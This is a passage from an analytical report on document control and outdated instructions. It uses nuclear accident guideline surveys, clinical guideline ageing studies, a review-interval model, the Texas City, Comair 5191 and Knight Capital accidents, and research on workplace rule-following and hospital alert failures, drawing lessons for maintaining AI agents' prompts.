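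### Accident guidelines at American nuclear plants

The NRC has better figures on upkeep, because it checked one set of documents at every plant. Severe accident management guidelines tell staff how to limit further damage and the release of radioactivity after a reactor core has been damaged. The American industry adopted them voluntarily in the 1990s, and the NRC's routine inspections did not cover them. After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, the agency ordered its resident inspectors to examine them, and it completed the inspection on 27 May, four weeks after the order (NRC 2011).

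ENEWSPF (2011), a news site, reprinted the NRC's press release on the survey results, which covered 104 operating reactors. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, gives a second tally of the same survey. He wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of the NRC, and had earlier taught the guidelines to NRC staff.

| What inspectors checked | NRC release, in ENEWSPF | Lochbaum |
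|---|---|---|
| Guidelines kept in the technical support centre | 97% | 97% |
| Guidelines kept in the control room | 89% | 89% |
| Guidelines kept in the emergency operations facility | 71% | – |
| Staff trained on them initially | 92% | 92% |
| Staff retrained periodically | – | 77% |
| Guidelines used in emergency drills | 61% | 60% |
| Guidelines updated when the plant changed | – | 75% |
| Upkeep built into the plant's own procedures | 42% | 47% |

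The gap in the last row may come from wording. The NRC counted plants that included the guidelines in their procedures for periodic review and revision, while Lochbaum counted plants whose administrative controls required them to keep the guidelines up to date.

Nearly every plant had put the documents where people would look for them and had trained staff on them once, but fewer than half had made anyone responsible for keeping them correct. 75% had updated them for changes to the plant, so on Lochbaum's figures at least 28% of plants did this without a rule requiring it. Conscientious engineers can evidently make up for a missing system, but a quarter of plants had not updated their documents.

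At the Watts Bar nuclear plant in Tennessee, for example, the guidelines included an instruction to switch on hydrogen recombiners, which remove the gas before it can explode, as it did at Fukushima. According to Lochbaum, the owner had stopped testing and maintaining the recombiners and planned to remove them. An operator could have discovered during a meltdown that the instruction was out of date.

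In its *Summary of Observations*, the NRC judged that none of the problems was a significant safety issue on its own. It wrote that plants appeared to update the guidelines for design changes, but it found no consistent approach to periodic review. Some plants also had copies that they did not properly control.

Inspectors visited every plant, so the survey isn't skewed towards the riskiest sites, as the FDA's inspections are. But most of the questions were about arrangements, such as whether a plant had a review schedule, and these don't establish whether its guidelines were correct. The survey also doesn't show that compulsory control would have worked better, because the inspectors didn't ask the same questions about the procedures for preventing core damage, which Lochbaum describes the NRC as supervising closely.

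Few organisations are legally required to review their agents' prompts, so most prompts are voluntary documents like these guidelines. The instructions most at risk of being out of date are probably those for rare events, such as a payment system failure, because errors in them can go unnoticed for years, while someone soon notices an error in a line that agents use every day.

### How quickly medical guidance goes out of date

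A clinical guideline is like an SOP in that a committee approves it and practitioners are expected to follow it. It is easier to study than an SOP because the evidence that could overturn it appears in dated publications. Researchers can work out when a guideline became wrong, even if nobody noticed at the time. They use survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate how long guidelines last. The method can include guidelines that are still valid when the study ends.

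Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, examined 17 guidelines published by a US government agency and still in circulation. They wrote criteria for when a guideline needs updating, surveyed the 170 members of the original panels, of whom 71% replied, and searched the literature up to March 2000. Seven guidelines needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid, and the researchers could reach no conclusion about one. They estimated that 10% of the guidelines were out of date after 3.6 years and about half after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6). They advised reassessing guidelines every three years.

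The agency's own report on the project, AHRQ (2002), judged seven guidelines obsolete enough to withdraw, including those on heart failure, unstable angina, cataract and depression. Of the three that remained sound, two were about pressure ulcers and one was about cardiac rehabilitation. Sixteen guidelines are too few to prove a pattern, but advice in fields with many new drugs could plausibly age faster than advice on nursing care. All seven obsolete guidelines had stayed in circulation until somebody checked them, so the failure was in retiring guidelines as well as in reviewing them.

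Shojania and colleagues did similar work on systematic reviews, which pool the results of all the trials on a question. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), they followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for new evidence that would substantively change the conclusions. The median review lasted 5.5 years before such evidence appeared, according to the results quoted in Trip Database's *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date* (2007). The evidence appeared within two years for 23% of reviews and already existed on the day of publication for 7%. The sample came from ACP Journal Club, a digest of research selected for practising doctors, so it may overrepresent fields where evidence changes quickly.

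That 7% arises because reviewers stop searching the literature months before their text appears, and new studies can come out in the meantime. An SOP that spends a long time in comment and approval can go out of date in the same way, and so can a model specification that reaches users only after training. A last check just before release would catch some of these cases, rather than leaving them for a review a year later.

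Individual recommendations in a guideline can go out of date within a few years. In the Spanish national guideline programme, methodologists and clinicians sampled 113 recommendations from four guidelines, on depression, prostate cancer, stroke and childhood obesity. They reran the literature searches over about four years and counted a recommendation as outdated from the date of the first new publication that could change it. The share still valid was 92% after one year, 86% after two, 81% after three and 78% after four. They advised looking for new evidence every 6 to 12 months, because waiting more than three years was potentially too long.

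These percentages are uncertain. Studies of how documents age depend on judging whether a publication is important enough to matter, and the Spanish clinicians and methodologists agreed poorly when they judged this separately. Most of these studies have also used very few documents. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*, a systematic review of the field, lists one study of six topics and two of a single guideline each, alongside the 17 guidelines studied by Shekelle and colleagues.

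The rate also depends heavily on whether the unit is a single recommendation or a whole document. If 81% of recommendations survive three years, each goes out of date at a rate of roughly 7% a year. Suppose a document contains ten recommendations that go out of date independently, and one wrong line is enough to make the document wrong. About half of such documents would then be out of date within a year. Real guidelines last longer, partly because their assessors overlook small faults and partly because recommendations on one subject tend to go out of date together. Small faults may matter more in an agent's instruction file, since the agent may act on the one bad line. Splitting a long file into short ones does not keep the instructions current for longer, but it lets a reviewer concentrate on the parts that change.

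### The share of time a document is wrong

An organisation choosing a review interval needs to know how much of the time its documents will be wrong. A short calculation gives this. Suppose that every review leaves the document correct, and that afterwards it goes out of date at a constant rate λ per year. The probability that it is still correct t years after the review is e^(−λt). Integrating this from 0 to T, where T is the interval between reviews in years, gives the expected time for which the document is correct:

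(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

Dividing by T gives the average share of time for which it is correct. Subtracting that from 1 gives the share for which it is out of date:

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The rate λ is ln 2 divided by the half-life. For the half-life of 5.8 years that Shekelle and colleagues found, λ is 0.693 / 5.8, or about 0.12 a year. With a review every three years, λT is 0.359 and 1 − e^(−λT) is 0.301, so the document is correct for 0.301 / 0.359, or 84%, of the time and out of date for 16%. An organisation with 100 such documents, reviewed on staggered dates, would expect about 16 to be out of date at any given time. If procedures at the EPA's laboratory in Georgia aged at the same rate, its four-year review interval would leave about 20% of them out of date.

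An agent's instructions may not go out of date at the same rate as medical advice, and a prompt that includes prices or tool names could do so much faster. The table gives the average share of time that instructions would be out of date, using the half-life for medical advice and two shorter half-lives chosen for illustration.

| Review interval | Half-life 5.8 years | Half-life 1 year | Half-life 6 months |
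|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 6 months | 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 1 year | 6% | 28% | 46% |
| 3 years | 16% | 58% | 76% |

The share of time a text is out of date depends only on the ratio of its review interval to its half-life, so any text reviewed once per half-life is out of date 28% of the time. Keeping that share below 5% requires about seven reviews per half-life, or one roughly every ten months for a text with a half-life of 5.8 years and every four weeks for one with a half-life of six months. If an organisation applied the yearly review it uses for SOPs to prompts with a six-month half-life, those prompts would be out of date nearly half the time.

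The formula flatters the reviewer, who in practice misses things. Suppose reviewers notice only half of the outdated documents. Some documents then begin each interval already wrong, and after several rounds their share, u, settles where

u = 0.5 × (1 − (1 − u)e^(−λT))

For the 5.8-year half-life and a three-year review interval, u is 0.23, and the average share of time a document is out of date rises from 16% to 35%. Reviewing every 18 months instead lowers it only to 21%. Documents would therefore be out of date less of the time with a thorough review every three years than with a careless one every 18 months.

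### When the rate is not constant

The guidelines behind the 5.8-year half-life went out of date slowly at first and then quickly, perhaps because new trials take years to run and report. At a constant rate with that half-life, 65% would still have been valid after 3.6 years, but Shekelle and colleagues found that 90% were. Fewer than 10% were out of date at any point in their first three years, so the average over that period was also below 10%. The formula's 16% is therefore too high for a new guideline. It would be too low for an old guideline that a committee had merely reaffirmed, because a new review date does not update the evidence.

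The Spanish recommendations showed the opposite pattern: 8% went out of date in the first year, then 7%, 5% and 4% of those still valid in each following year. A mixture of fragile and durable advice would produce this pattern, because the fragile recommendations go out of date first. Recommendations with many new publications on their topic were also more likely to need updating. For a collection of this kind, an early first review finds more faults than a later one would, and reviewers can wait longer before rechecking the recommendations that are still valid.

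Systematic reviews come closest to the assumption that documents go out of date at a constant rate. If the median review goes out of date after 5.5 years, a constant rate predicts that 22% will be out of date within two years, and Shojania and colleagues observed 23%. The formula doesn't account for the 7% that were already out of date at publication.

Shared causes introduce a larger error into the calculation than a curve of the wrong shape. A reorganisation can make the names and job titles in every procedure wrong at once, and a new refund policy does the same to every prompt that mentions refunds. The average over many years may still be right, but nearly all the documents are wrong on a few days and none are on most others. No review interval handles this well, so changes need to trigger reviews, as they do under OSHA's rule for chemical plants. A constant rate is also wrong for instructions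 that expire on a known date, such as holiday opening hours.

### Living guidelines

In a living guideline, the panel keeps watching for new evidence and revises individual recommendations when it appears, without waiting to reissue the whole document. The ageing figures are a fair argument for this approach. At the Spanish rate of about 7% a year, a recommendation reviewed every three years is out of date about 10% of the time. Checking every six months would cut that to about 2%, if the check finds what has changed and the panel acts at once. A panel that takes a year to agree on new wording would lose most of the benefit.

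Forty-three people spent 1,171 hours checking the four Spanish guidelines for new evidence, with almost half that time going to the first screening of the 39,136 references they retrieved. Of the publications they linked to the 113 sampled recommendations, 69 were important enough to call for a possible update, and these affected 25 recommendations.

However, checking more often need not multiply this work. The time spent sifting depends mainly on how much researchers have published, and eight half-yearly searches cover the same publications as one search after four years. Each round does add the fixed work of running the search, convening the experts and issuing a new version. A fleet operator can leave the daily comparison of tool descriptions and policy pages to software, but deciding whether a difference makes an instruction wrong still takes judgement. Coding agents' instruction files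 also end up referring to files and commands that no longer exist, and software can check for those without subject expertise.

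## Accidents in which outdated instructions played a part

The ageing figures are a rough guide to how often documents are wrong, but not to how often a wrong document hurts anyone. Official investigators have described a few harmful cases in detail, including a refinery explosion in 2005, an airliner crash in 2006 and a trading loss in 2012. In each case, people or computers were working from an instruction that a later change had made wrong. The investigators considered the outdated instruction central to the trading loss and one of many causes of the explosion, but they blamed the crash mainly on the pilots.

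### BP Texas City: certified but out of date

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated for two years. CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) draws on 370 interviews, more than 30,000 documents and computer records from five years of start-ups.

Operators were restarting a 170-foot distillation tower after a month of maintenance. The start-up procedure required them to fill the bottom of the tower until the level gauge read 50%, or about 6.5 feet of liquid, and then set an outlet valve to automatic so that liquid would flow out to storage as more came in. Instead, the night shift filled the tower until the gauge read 99%, and then stopped. In the morning the control board operator closed the outlet valve because he believed he had been told not to send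 liquid to storage. Liquid then flowed in for more than three hours with little or none leaving.

The gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom of the tower, and it was badly calibrated. At 1:04 p.m. it showed about 8 feet of liquid when the true level was 158 feet. The tower overflowed, the relief valves opened, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off. The vapour caught fire at 1:20 p.m., probably ignited by an idling pickup truck. All the dead were contractors in or near trailers that BP had put close to the unit.

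By then the start-up procedure matched neither the equipment nor the way people used it. In March 2004, after an inspection found corrosion, BP had lowered the pressure at which the tower's relief valves opened from at least 70 pounds per square inch to between 40 and 42, but nobody added the change to the procedure.

Working practice had also drifted. The liquid level tended to swing during start-up, and operators knew that a very low level could damage the furnace, so they overfilled the tower on purpose and often controlled the outlet valve by hand. The CSB compared 19 start-ups between April 2000 and the day of the explosion. In 15 of them the liquid rose above the range of the gauge, so operators could not tell how much was in the tower. Only one start-up stayed within the limits for both level and pressure.

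The procedure also had no instructions for stopping halfway and letting another crew resume. The night operator had not marked off the steps he had completed, so the day operator had to work out the state of the tower from a brief logbook entry.

BP had several controls that could have caught these problems. Its policy required a hazard review before anyone revised a start-up procedure, but managers let operators and supervisors add, change or delete steps without one. Staff could write "N/A" beside any step and proceed differently. In a separate safety review before start-up, a technical team would have checked the procedures, but nobody held the review because the coordinator for that area did not know it applied.

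Managers also signed the yearly certificate that OSHA's rule requires, stating that the procedures were up to date and complete. The CSB found a "check the box" habit at the refinery, in which staff ticked off requirements that nobody had met. Managers had access to the computer records that later revealed the pattern across 19 start-ups, but engineers and supervisors said they were unaware of the deviations. Managers could certify the procedure without comparing it with those records.

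Auditors came closer to finding the problem in 2001, when a team from other BP sites found that some of the refinery's operating procedures were out of date and did not reflect practice. The team recommended a full audit of the procedures in every unit. A second audit in 2004 covered procedures in the unit that later exploded but reported no findings specific to that unit. These audits lasted a week, relied on samples and mainly examined management systems, so a procedure with the right signatures could pass even if nobody followed it.

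The CSB listed outdated and ineffective procedures among seven factors behind the overfilling. The others included faulty instruments, poor communication between shifts, weak supervision and operators who had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. The CSB also included budget cuts and the board's poor oversight of safety among the root causes. One of its seven recommendations to the refinery was to update start-up procedures to reflect actual conditions. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion* (2006) reports that BP's investigators named start-up procedures, together with how staff applied their knowledge and skills, as one of four critical factors.

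BP emphasised that following the procedure would have prevented the explosion, which is probably true, because the steps on the 50% level and the outlet valve were still sound. The CSB replied that managers had left the procedure out of date and accepted years of deviations, which taught operators to treat all of it as optional. The procedure's opening lines even described it as a "guide".

The CSB's explanation is plausible, but operators also had a practical reason to overfill the tower, which was to protect the furnace. They might have kept overfilling it under a revised procedure unless engineers fixed the swings in level. Updating the procedure would have helped most if it had led someone to ask why nobody followed the old one.

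BP never compared its written instructions with what its workers did. That comparison would be fairly easy for a fleet of AI agents, because their software can log every tool call. If most runs skip a step, either the step is wrong or the agents are disregarding a correct instruction, and someone needs to find out which before certifying the text.

### Comair flight 5191: a wrong chart and a missing notice

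Before dawn on 27 August 2006, a controller at Blue Grass Airport in Lexington, Kentucky, cleared Comair flight 5191 to take off from runway 22, which was 7,003 feet long. The pilots turned onto runway 26 by mistake. It was 3,501 feet long, and the aircraft needed 3,744 feet to reach liftoff speed. The crash killed 49 of the 50 people on board.

The airport was nearing the end of a construction project that had changed the route to the main runway. When the airport reopened on 20 August after a short closure, part of taxiway A was shut and connecting taxiway A5 had become the new taxiway A. The crew's chart dated from January and showed neither change, according to Plane & Pilot's *What If*.

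Two controls should have corrected this. The first was a new chart, but the pilots' union, ALPA (2012), told investigators that Jeppesen, which supplied the crew's charts, had received the change and failed to publish it because of a software error.

The old chart showed the airport before its latest changes, but the new one would have been wrong too. When Jeppesen issued it after the crash, several users reported that it showed the layout planned for the end of construction, according to FlightGlobal's *Comair advises crews that revised chart of airport where CRJ200 crashed*. The FAA had sent chart makers a new diagram at the end of June, apparently based on the airport's plans for the finished layout. ALPA described the FAA's published data as accurate, which is hard to reconcile with this account.

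An instruction can be wrong because it arrives too early. If a company gives its agents new refund terms on Monday but the terms start on Thursday, the agents will misinform customers for three days. A fixed effective date does not solve this if the change is delayed, as construction projects often are. It is safer to release the new text only when someone confirms that the change has happened.

The second control was a notice to airmen (NOTAM), a short message that warns pilots of temporary changes. The airport had issued a correct local notice about the closed taxiway, but nobody made sure that it reached the crew. It was missing from both the flight paperwork that Comair gave them and the recorded airport information that pilots listen to before departure, which ALPA described as the only two normal ways for a crew to receive such notices.

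The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) nevertheless found that the probable cause of the accident was the pilots' failure to use the available cues to locate the aircraft and to check that they were on the right runway. It named two contributing factors. The pilots had talked about unrelated matters while taxiing, and the FAA had not required controllers to authorise each runway crossing separately.

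The NTSB's 28 findings, reproduced in FAA's *LEX Findings* (2022), include the chart's inaccurate taxiway labels and the undelivered notice. But the board concluded that the pilots did not need the notice to find their way, so its absence "was not a factor". It also found that the controller's failure to tell them about the altered taxiway was likely not a factor.

Good evidence supported putting the emphasis on the crew. Two other regional jets had used the same signs and markings to taxi to runway 22 and had taken off minutes earlier, according to FAA's *Bombardier CL-600-2B19*. The NTSB found no reports of pilots having trouble with the new layout in the week since the airport reopened. The Comair jet also stood for about 50 seconds at the entrance to runway 26, where the pilots could have seen the sign and the number painted on the runway. Another airliner crew had made the same mistake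 at Lexington in 1993, long before the construction, but the controllers noticed and cancelled the take-off.

ALPA gave the documents more weight, arguing that accurate charts, signs and notices are layers of protection and that procedures alone could not prevent a tragedy without them. The union had an interest in defending its members, but part of its argument still holds given the NTSB's findings. Other crews' success shows that pilots could find the runway, but it doesn't rule out that a correct chart would have reduced the risk. If the outdated chart had raised the chance of a wrong turn from one in a million departures to one in a hundred thousand, a week without complaints would still have been likely.

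Still, the crash is weak evidence that outdated documents cause accidents, and better evidence of how an update can fail to reach its users. The FAA later asked airports to send pilots and airlines diagrams of construction work to supplement the text notices, according to AviationPros' *FAA Wants Airports to Do a Better Job of Giving Runway Info*.

### Knight Capital: old code on one server

At Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, the outdated instruction was computer code. The main official account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

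Knight Capital used an automated router that took customers' orders and sent smaller orders into the market to fill them. In 2012 the firm updated the router to handle orders for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was introducing for retail investors. The new code used a flag, a marker in an order that tells the software which function to run. Knight had previously used the same flag to start a function that it had since retired but not deleted from its servers.

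The router ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that no other technician checked the work. When the new orders arrived on 1 August 2012, seven servers handled them correctly, but on the eighth the flag started the old function.

The old function had originally counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight had since moved the counting to another part of the software and never retested the old code. The server could therefore no longer detect that an order was complete, and it kept sending more orders.

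This went on for about 45 minutes. Knight's computers sent more than 4 million orders into the market while processing 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares, according to Courthouse News. Knight lost more than $460 million.

Knight could have prevented this with ordinary controls, such as deleting the old code, choosing a new flag or having a second person compare the eight servers. The SEC's charges concerned largely the same lapses. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, they included failures to ensure the orderly deployment of new code, to prevent leftover code from running and to guide employees' responses to serious incidents. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, in the agency's first case under a rule on firms' access to the markets.

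The SEC's order has a narrower purpose than an accident report, since it had to establish only that Knight's controls fell short of a legal requirement. Knight settled, so no court tested the findings. But the causal link is much clearer than at Texas City or Lexington, because the old code placed the unwanted orders itself, without anyone having to read it, believe it or decide whether to follow it.

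### Retirement and roll-out across a fleet

Knight had stopped using the old function without removing it. The EPA laboratory in Georgia avoids a similar problem by moving old procedures to a restricted folder, where staff are unlikely to pick them up by accident. For an agent, marking an instruction as no longer used is not enough if a file search can still bring the text back into its context.

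The reused flag was also dangerous because it had different meanings on different servers. Suppose a company's agents once had a tool called "close_case" that issued a refund and ended the conversation. The company later gives that name to a tool that only ends the conversation. An agent with the old description could then promise a customer a refund that never arrives. The simplest precaution is never to reuse the name of a retired tool or instruction.

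Knight's update also reached seven of its eight servers, and the one it missed was enough to cause the loss. Such a miss becomes more likely as a fleet grows. If each copy has a probability p of updating correctly, and the copies fail independently, the probability that all n copies are correct is pⁿ. With a 99% success rate and 100 agents, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one agent would miss the update about 63% of the time.

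A central file removes many of these separate chances of failure, but changes to it do not reach agents in the middle of a long session. An operator can have each agent's software report which version it has loaded, and stop any agent that reports the wrong version or none.

The order of the steps also matters. Many organisations release a change to a few machines first, so that a mistake does less damage. The old and new versions then run side by side for a while, which is safe only if the old version can handle whatever it receives. Knight could have held back the new type of order until it had confirmed that all eight servers had the new code. Similarly, a company that uses agents could check that every agent has the new refund policy before telling customers about it.

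Undoing a change is also riskier when old instructions haven't been fully retired. Restoring last month's prompt may fix a fault in the new one, but it also brings back every instruction the new prompt removed. An operator therefore needs to check an old version against current policies before restoring it, even if it worked well at the time.

### Where control failed

The failures can be sorted by the four tasks of document control.

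| Task | Texas City | Comair 5191 | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioning | Staff marked an outdated start-up procedure as current | The crew had an old chart, and the next one showed a future layout | One server had different code from the other seven |
| Review | Managers certified the procedure without comparing it with practice | The new diagram did not match the airport during construction | Nobody checked the roll-out or retested the old function |
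| Retirement | Not a main issue | The old chart stayed in use after the taxiways changed | The old function stayed on the servers and its flag was reused |
| Traceability | The night shift did not record which steps it had completed | Not a main issue | Not a main issue |

Review failed in all three cases. The useful check would have been against the record of past start-ups at Texas City, the taxiways themselves at Lexington, and the code on each server at Knight, rather than against paperwork.

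The missing notice at Lexington was a failure of delivery, since the airport had issued a current notice. It does not fit neatly into any of the four tasks. Organisations that keep good master copies can easily overlook such failures, because everything in the central register looks correct.

Traceability appears only once in the table, partly because poor traceability rarely causes an accident by itself. Traceability mainly helps after an accident. The CSB could reconstruct 19 start-ups from data the control system had stored, even though the operators' written records were poor.

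### How much three accidents can prove

Investigators examined all three cases because something went badly wrong, and they seldom write long reports about outdated procedures that did no harm. Their reports still contain hints of such cases. Operators at Texas City had completed 18 start-ups in the previous five years without a disaster like the one in March 2005, although two of those start-ups probably forced the relief valves open. Pilots used the altered taxiways at Lexington for a week without reported navigation problems. Knight's old function did no such damage until the flag was reused. These examples don't give a rate of harm, because nobody counted how often people or machines relied on an outdated instruction.

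Investigators are also likely to find outdated documents whether or not those documents contributed to the accident. If documents age at the same rate as medical guidelines and are reviewed every three years, about 16% are out of date at any time. If an investigator examines ten such documents, and they go out of date independently, the chance that at least one is out of date is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. Finding an outdated procedure after an accident is therefore weak evidence that it contributed, unless the investigator can show how.

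How much weight investigators give a document also depends on their method. The CSB modelled its work on the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which criticised investigations that stop at the person closest to the failure. The CSB therefore looked for organisational causes, which include document control. The NTSB had to state a probable cause, and attributed the crash to what the pilots did. If the two agencies had swapped cases, outdated documents might have featured less in the Texas City report and more in the Lexington one.

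It is also uncertain what better document control would have changed. It would very probably have prevented Knight's loss, because the flag would have had no old code to start. The NTSB's reasoning implies that delivering the missing notice would not have saved flight 5191. At Texas City, a current procedure might have led operators to take the 50% limit seriously, but they would still have had a misleading gauge, a failed alarm and too few experienced staff. The explosion would also have killed fewer people if BP had put the trailers elsewhere, regardless of the procedure.

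Reports of AI incidents have the same bias towards cases that ended badly, but companies that run agents can collect the missing data. If their logs record which instructions each run used, then once they find an outdated instruction they can count every run that used it, including those where nothing went wrong.

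## How people and rule-based software act on outdated procedures

An outdated instruction does harm only when a person or program acts on it. The operators at Texas City had stopped following parts of their start-up procedure, while the server at Knight Capital ran its old function exactly as written. Research on workplaces and hospital software has found many more cases of both kinds. In either kind, the document's owner may not learn of the fault for years.

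### Why workers depart from the text

In *Safety clutter*, Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues (2026) studied how people in construction treat safety procedures. They held three discussions, each a day long, with 29 safety professionals. One researcher then spent about 200 hours at 11 construction sites, following 26 people, including foremen, superintendents and a lead welder, for full shifts.

Participants generally accepted the purpose of briefings, inspections and permits, but complained that they took too long and fitted the job badly. One crew had three meetings, the first at 6:25, before starting the job at 9:25. An online hazard form took 45 minutes, partly because many of its steps didn't apply to the work. The training for new workers still covered a task that the job no longer involved, and one participant explained that "it stays because it has always been there". The researchers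 chose sites for variety, so the findings don't measure how common these complaints are.

Hospitals have better data because their software logs each time someone dismisses an instruction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupted doctors' or nurses' work at the Mayo Clinic from January to June 2023. Eleven of the alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff overrode those eleven about 95% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for the rest.

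A panel of the clinic's experts reviewed eight of the eleven alerts and attributed four to regulatory requirements, three to poor design and one to overlapping work. One alert, for example, warned doctors that nobody had verified a patient's medicines when the pharmacist had simply not finished verifying them. The logs record that staff dismissed these alerts, but not whether they were right to do so.

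Another alert seems to have gone out of date during the study. It warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection, and overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the clinic ended universal masking for COVID-19. Technical staff found no error in the rule and no recent change to it. The end of masking may explain the timing better than the number of overrides, because most came from one site, where many nurses were new and felt that checking isolation was the job of infection-control staff.

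Workers also break rules because they misjudge the danger. *Catching them at it* (Iszatt-White, 2007), an ethnography of rule-breaking in road maintenance, deals partly with risks whose known outcomes people underestimate. A supervisor who sees a skipped step can't tell from that alone whether the worker misjudged a risk or noticed that the step is obsolete.

### Rules as limits and rules as guidance

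Researchers disagree about how to interpret a skipped step in a procedure. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed the literature since 1986 on workplace safety rules and found two views of them. In the top-down view, rules are fixed, comprehensive limits that an organisation imposes on its workers, and violations are bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the bottom-up view, rules are local and changeable, and adapting them to varied situations is much of a worker's competence. If a nurse skips a step, a manager with the top-down view would retrain the nurse, while one with the bottom-up view would ask whether the step still makes sense.

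Either view can lead to an accident. *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail* (Dekker, 2003) describes a double bind in which operators can fail by sticking to a procedure they needed to adapt, or by adapting it wrongly. The overfilling at Texas City, which operators did to protect the furnace, was an adaptation that went wrong. Operators have to choose without the hindsight that makes the mistake easy to identify after an accident.

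In a companion paper, *Working to rule or working safely?* (2013), Hale and Borys propose a way of managing rules that draws on both views. Workers would help write the rules and, more importantly, keep them up to date through regular discussion with their supervisors, who would take problems to the technical, safety and legal experts. The EPA's guidance, by contrast, relies largely on scheduled reviews once a procedure is in use. Hale and Borys offered their framework for testing in the field, so it is not yet a proven method.

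### Safety clutter and the case for strict adherence

The bottom-up view has a more radical relative, which holds that many procedures shouldn't exist. Raheemy and colleagues trace the term "safety clutter" to a 2018 article by Rae and colleagues, who used it for procedures, documents, roles and activities that pile up in the name of safety without making operational work safer. Rae and colleagues identified three ways in which this happens:

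- Duplication, when several activities serve the same purpose.
- Generalisation, when a rule spreads beyond the work it was meant for, such as when office staff have to follow protocols for dangerous fieldwork.
- Over-specification, when a simple practice acquires so much detail that it becomes a bureaucratic task.

Rules accumulate because adding one is easier than removing one. An accident creates pressure for new requirements, but few events prompt anyone to consider removing old ones. Construction workers told Raheemy and colleagues that, after an accident, everyone had to repeat training they had already taken.

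Clutter probably makes stale instructions harder to catch. Reviewers have more text to check, and workers who are used to irrelevant steps have little reason to report another one. The evidence that clutter causes injuries is much weaker, as Raheemy and colleagues acknowledge. They recorded what people considered wasteful and did not measure whether any activity prevented accidents. Workers are good at noticing wasted time, but if a check prevented one death in 10,000 shifts, nearly everyone who performed it would think it was useless.

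Defenders of strict adherence want workers to leave such judgements to the procedure's owner. Aviation Business Journal (2019), a trade magazine, advises readers to use the prescribed procedure every time. If something in it is wrong, incomplete or unclear, they should take it to the quality department or the person responsible instead of devising their own fix. Mechanics should report a wrong step rather than carry it out, so that the owner can correct it for everyone.

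The weakness of this advice is that it depends on an owner who responds. *Survey of Aviation Technical Manuals, Phase 2 Report*, by Chaparro, Groff and colleagues, reports that the five aircraft manufacturers surveyed in the project's first phase made limited use of user comments, did little to validate procedures and did not systematically track errors in their manuals. In the second phase, technicians generally rated the manuals as accurate but hard to use. A mechanic whose aircraft is due out in the morning, and who doubts that anyone will answer a report, has a strong reason to work around a mistake without reporting it.

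### Silent repair

In *When the Maintenance Manual is Wrong*, Goglia describes an aircraft maintenance manual that contained a wrong illustration for decades. Goglia, who worked as an aircraft mechanic and later served on the National Transportation Safety Board, believes mechanics had worked out that it was wrong and were setting up the controls correctly, but they never got the manual changed. The workaround worked until a flight that ended in an accident. In his experience, manufacturers' manuals are often a problem, and mechanics usually work around the errors without getting them corrected.

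That is one man's judgement, though he has seen the problem as both a mechanic and an investigator. When mechanics silently correct for an error in the manual, they prevent harm but also hide the error. The aircraft flies safely, the paperwork looks normal and the manual's publisher hears nothing. Only people who have done the job before know the correction, so newcomers have just the picture to follow.

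Mechanics can report an error formally through a publication change request. Hamblin and Chaparro set out to analyse these requests because, they wrote, nobody had studied what kinds of errors manufacturers' manuals contain. But the requests cover only reported errors, so a manual with few requests may be accurate, or its users may have given up reporting.

A simple calculation shows how much reporting matters. Suppose that each time someone uses a faulty instruction, there is a probability f that they follow it and do the job wrong, and a probability r that they report it and the owner corrects it. The rest of the time they quietly work around it. If the wrong jobs don't themselves expose the fault, the expected number of wrong jobs before the correction is

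f / r

If an expert crew following a faulty procedure gets the job wrong in 0.2% of uses but reports the fault in only 0.05%, it will do four jobs wrong, on average, before the owner corrects the text. A less experienced crew that gets 5% wrong but reports the fault in 10% of uses will do half a job wrong on average. The expert crew is 25 times less likely to make the mistake in any one use, but it does eight times as many jobs wrong because the fault stays in the text much longer. These rates are invented, but they show why managers can't judge a document by how smoothly the work is going.

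### Four faulty alerts in Boston

Software that applies fixed rules cannot work around them. In hospitals, clinical decision support software checks patients' records against such rules and alerts staff when one applies. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures of this software at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They used the number of alerts on normal days to estimate how many the software should have shown during each failure, and compared that estimate with the actual count.

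| Alert | What went wrong | Effect | Duration | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone | The drug's code changed | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years | A failed demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two stray conditions | 176,708 alerts missing | 850 days | Graphs of past alerts |
| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade introduced an error | 859,182 extra alerts | A few days | Users' reports |
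| Antiplatelet drugs for heart disease | An outside drug classification service failed | 69,592 extra alerts | 19 days | Users' reports |

The first case most closely fits the definition of a stale instruction. Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, can disturb the thyroid, so the hospital wanted a yearly thyroid test for anyone who had taken it for at least a year. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the software rule, which still checked for code 40.

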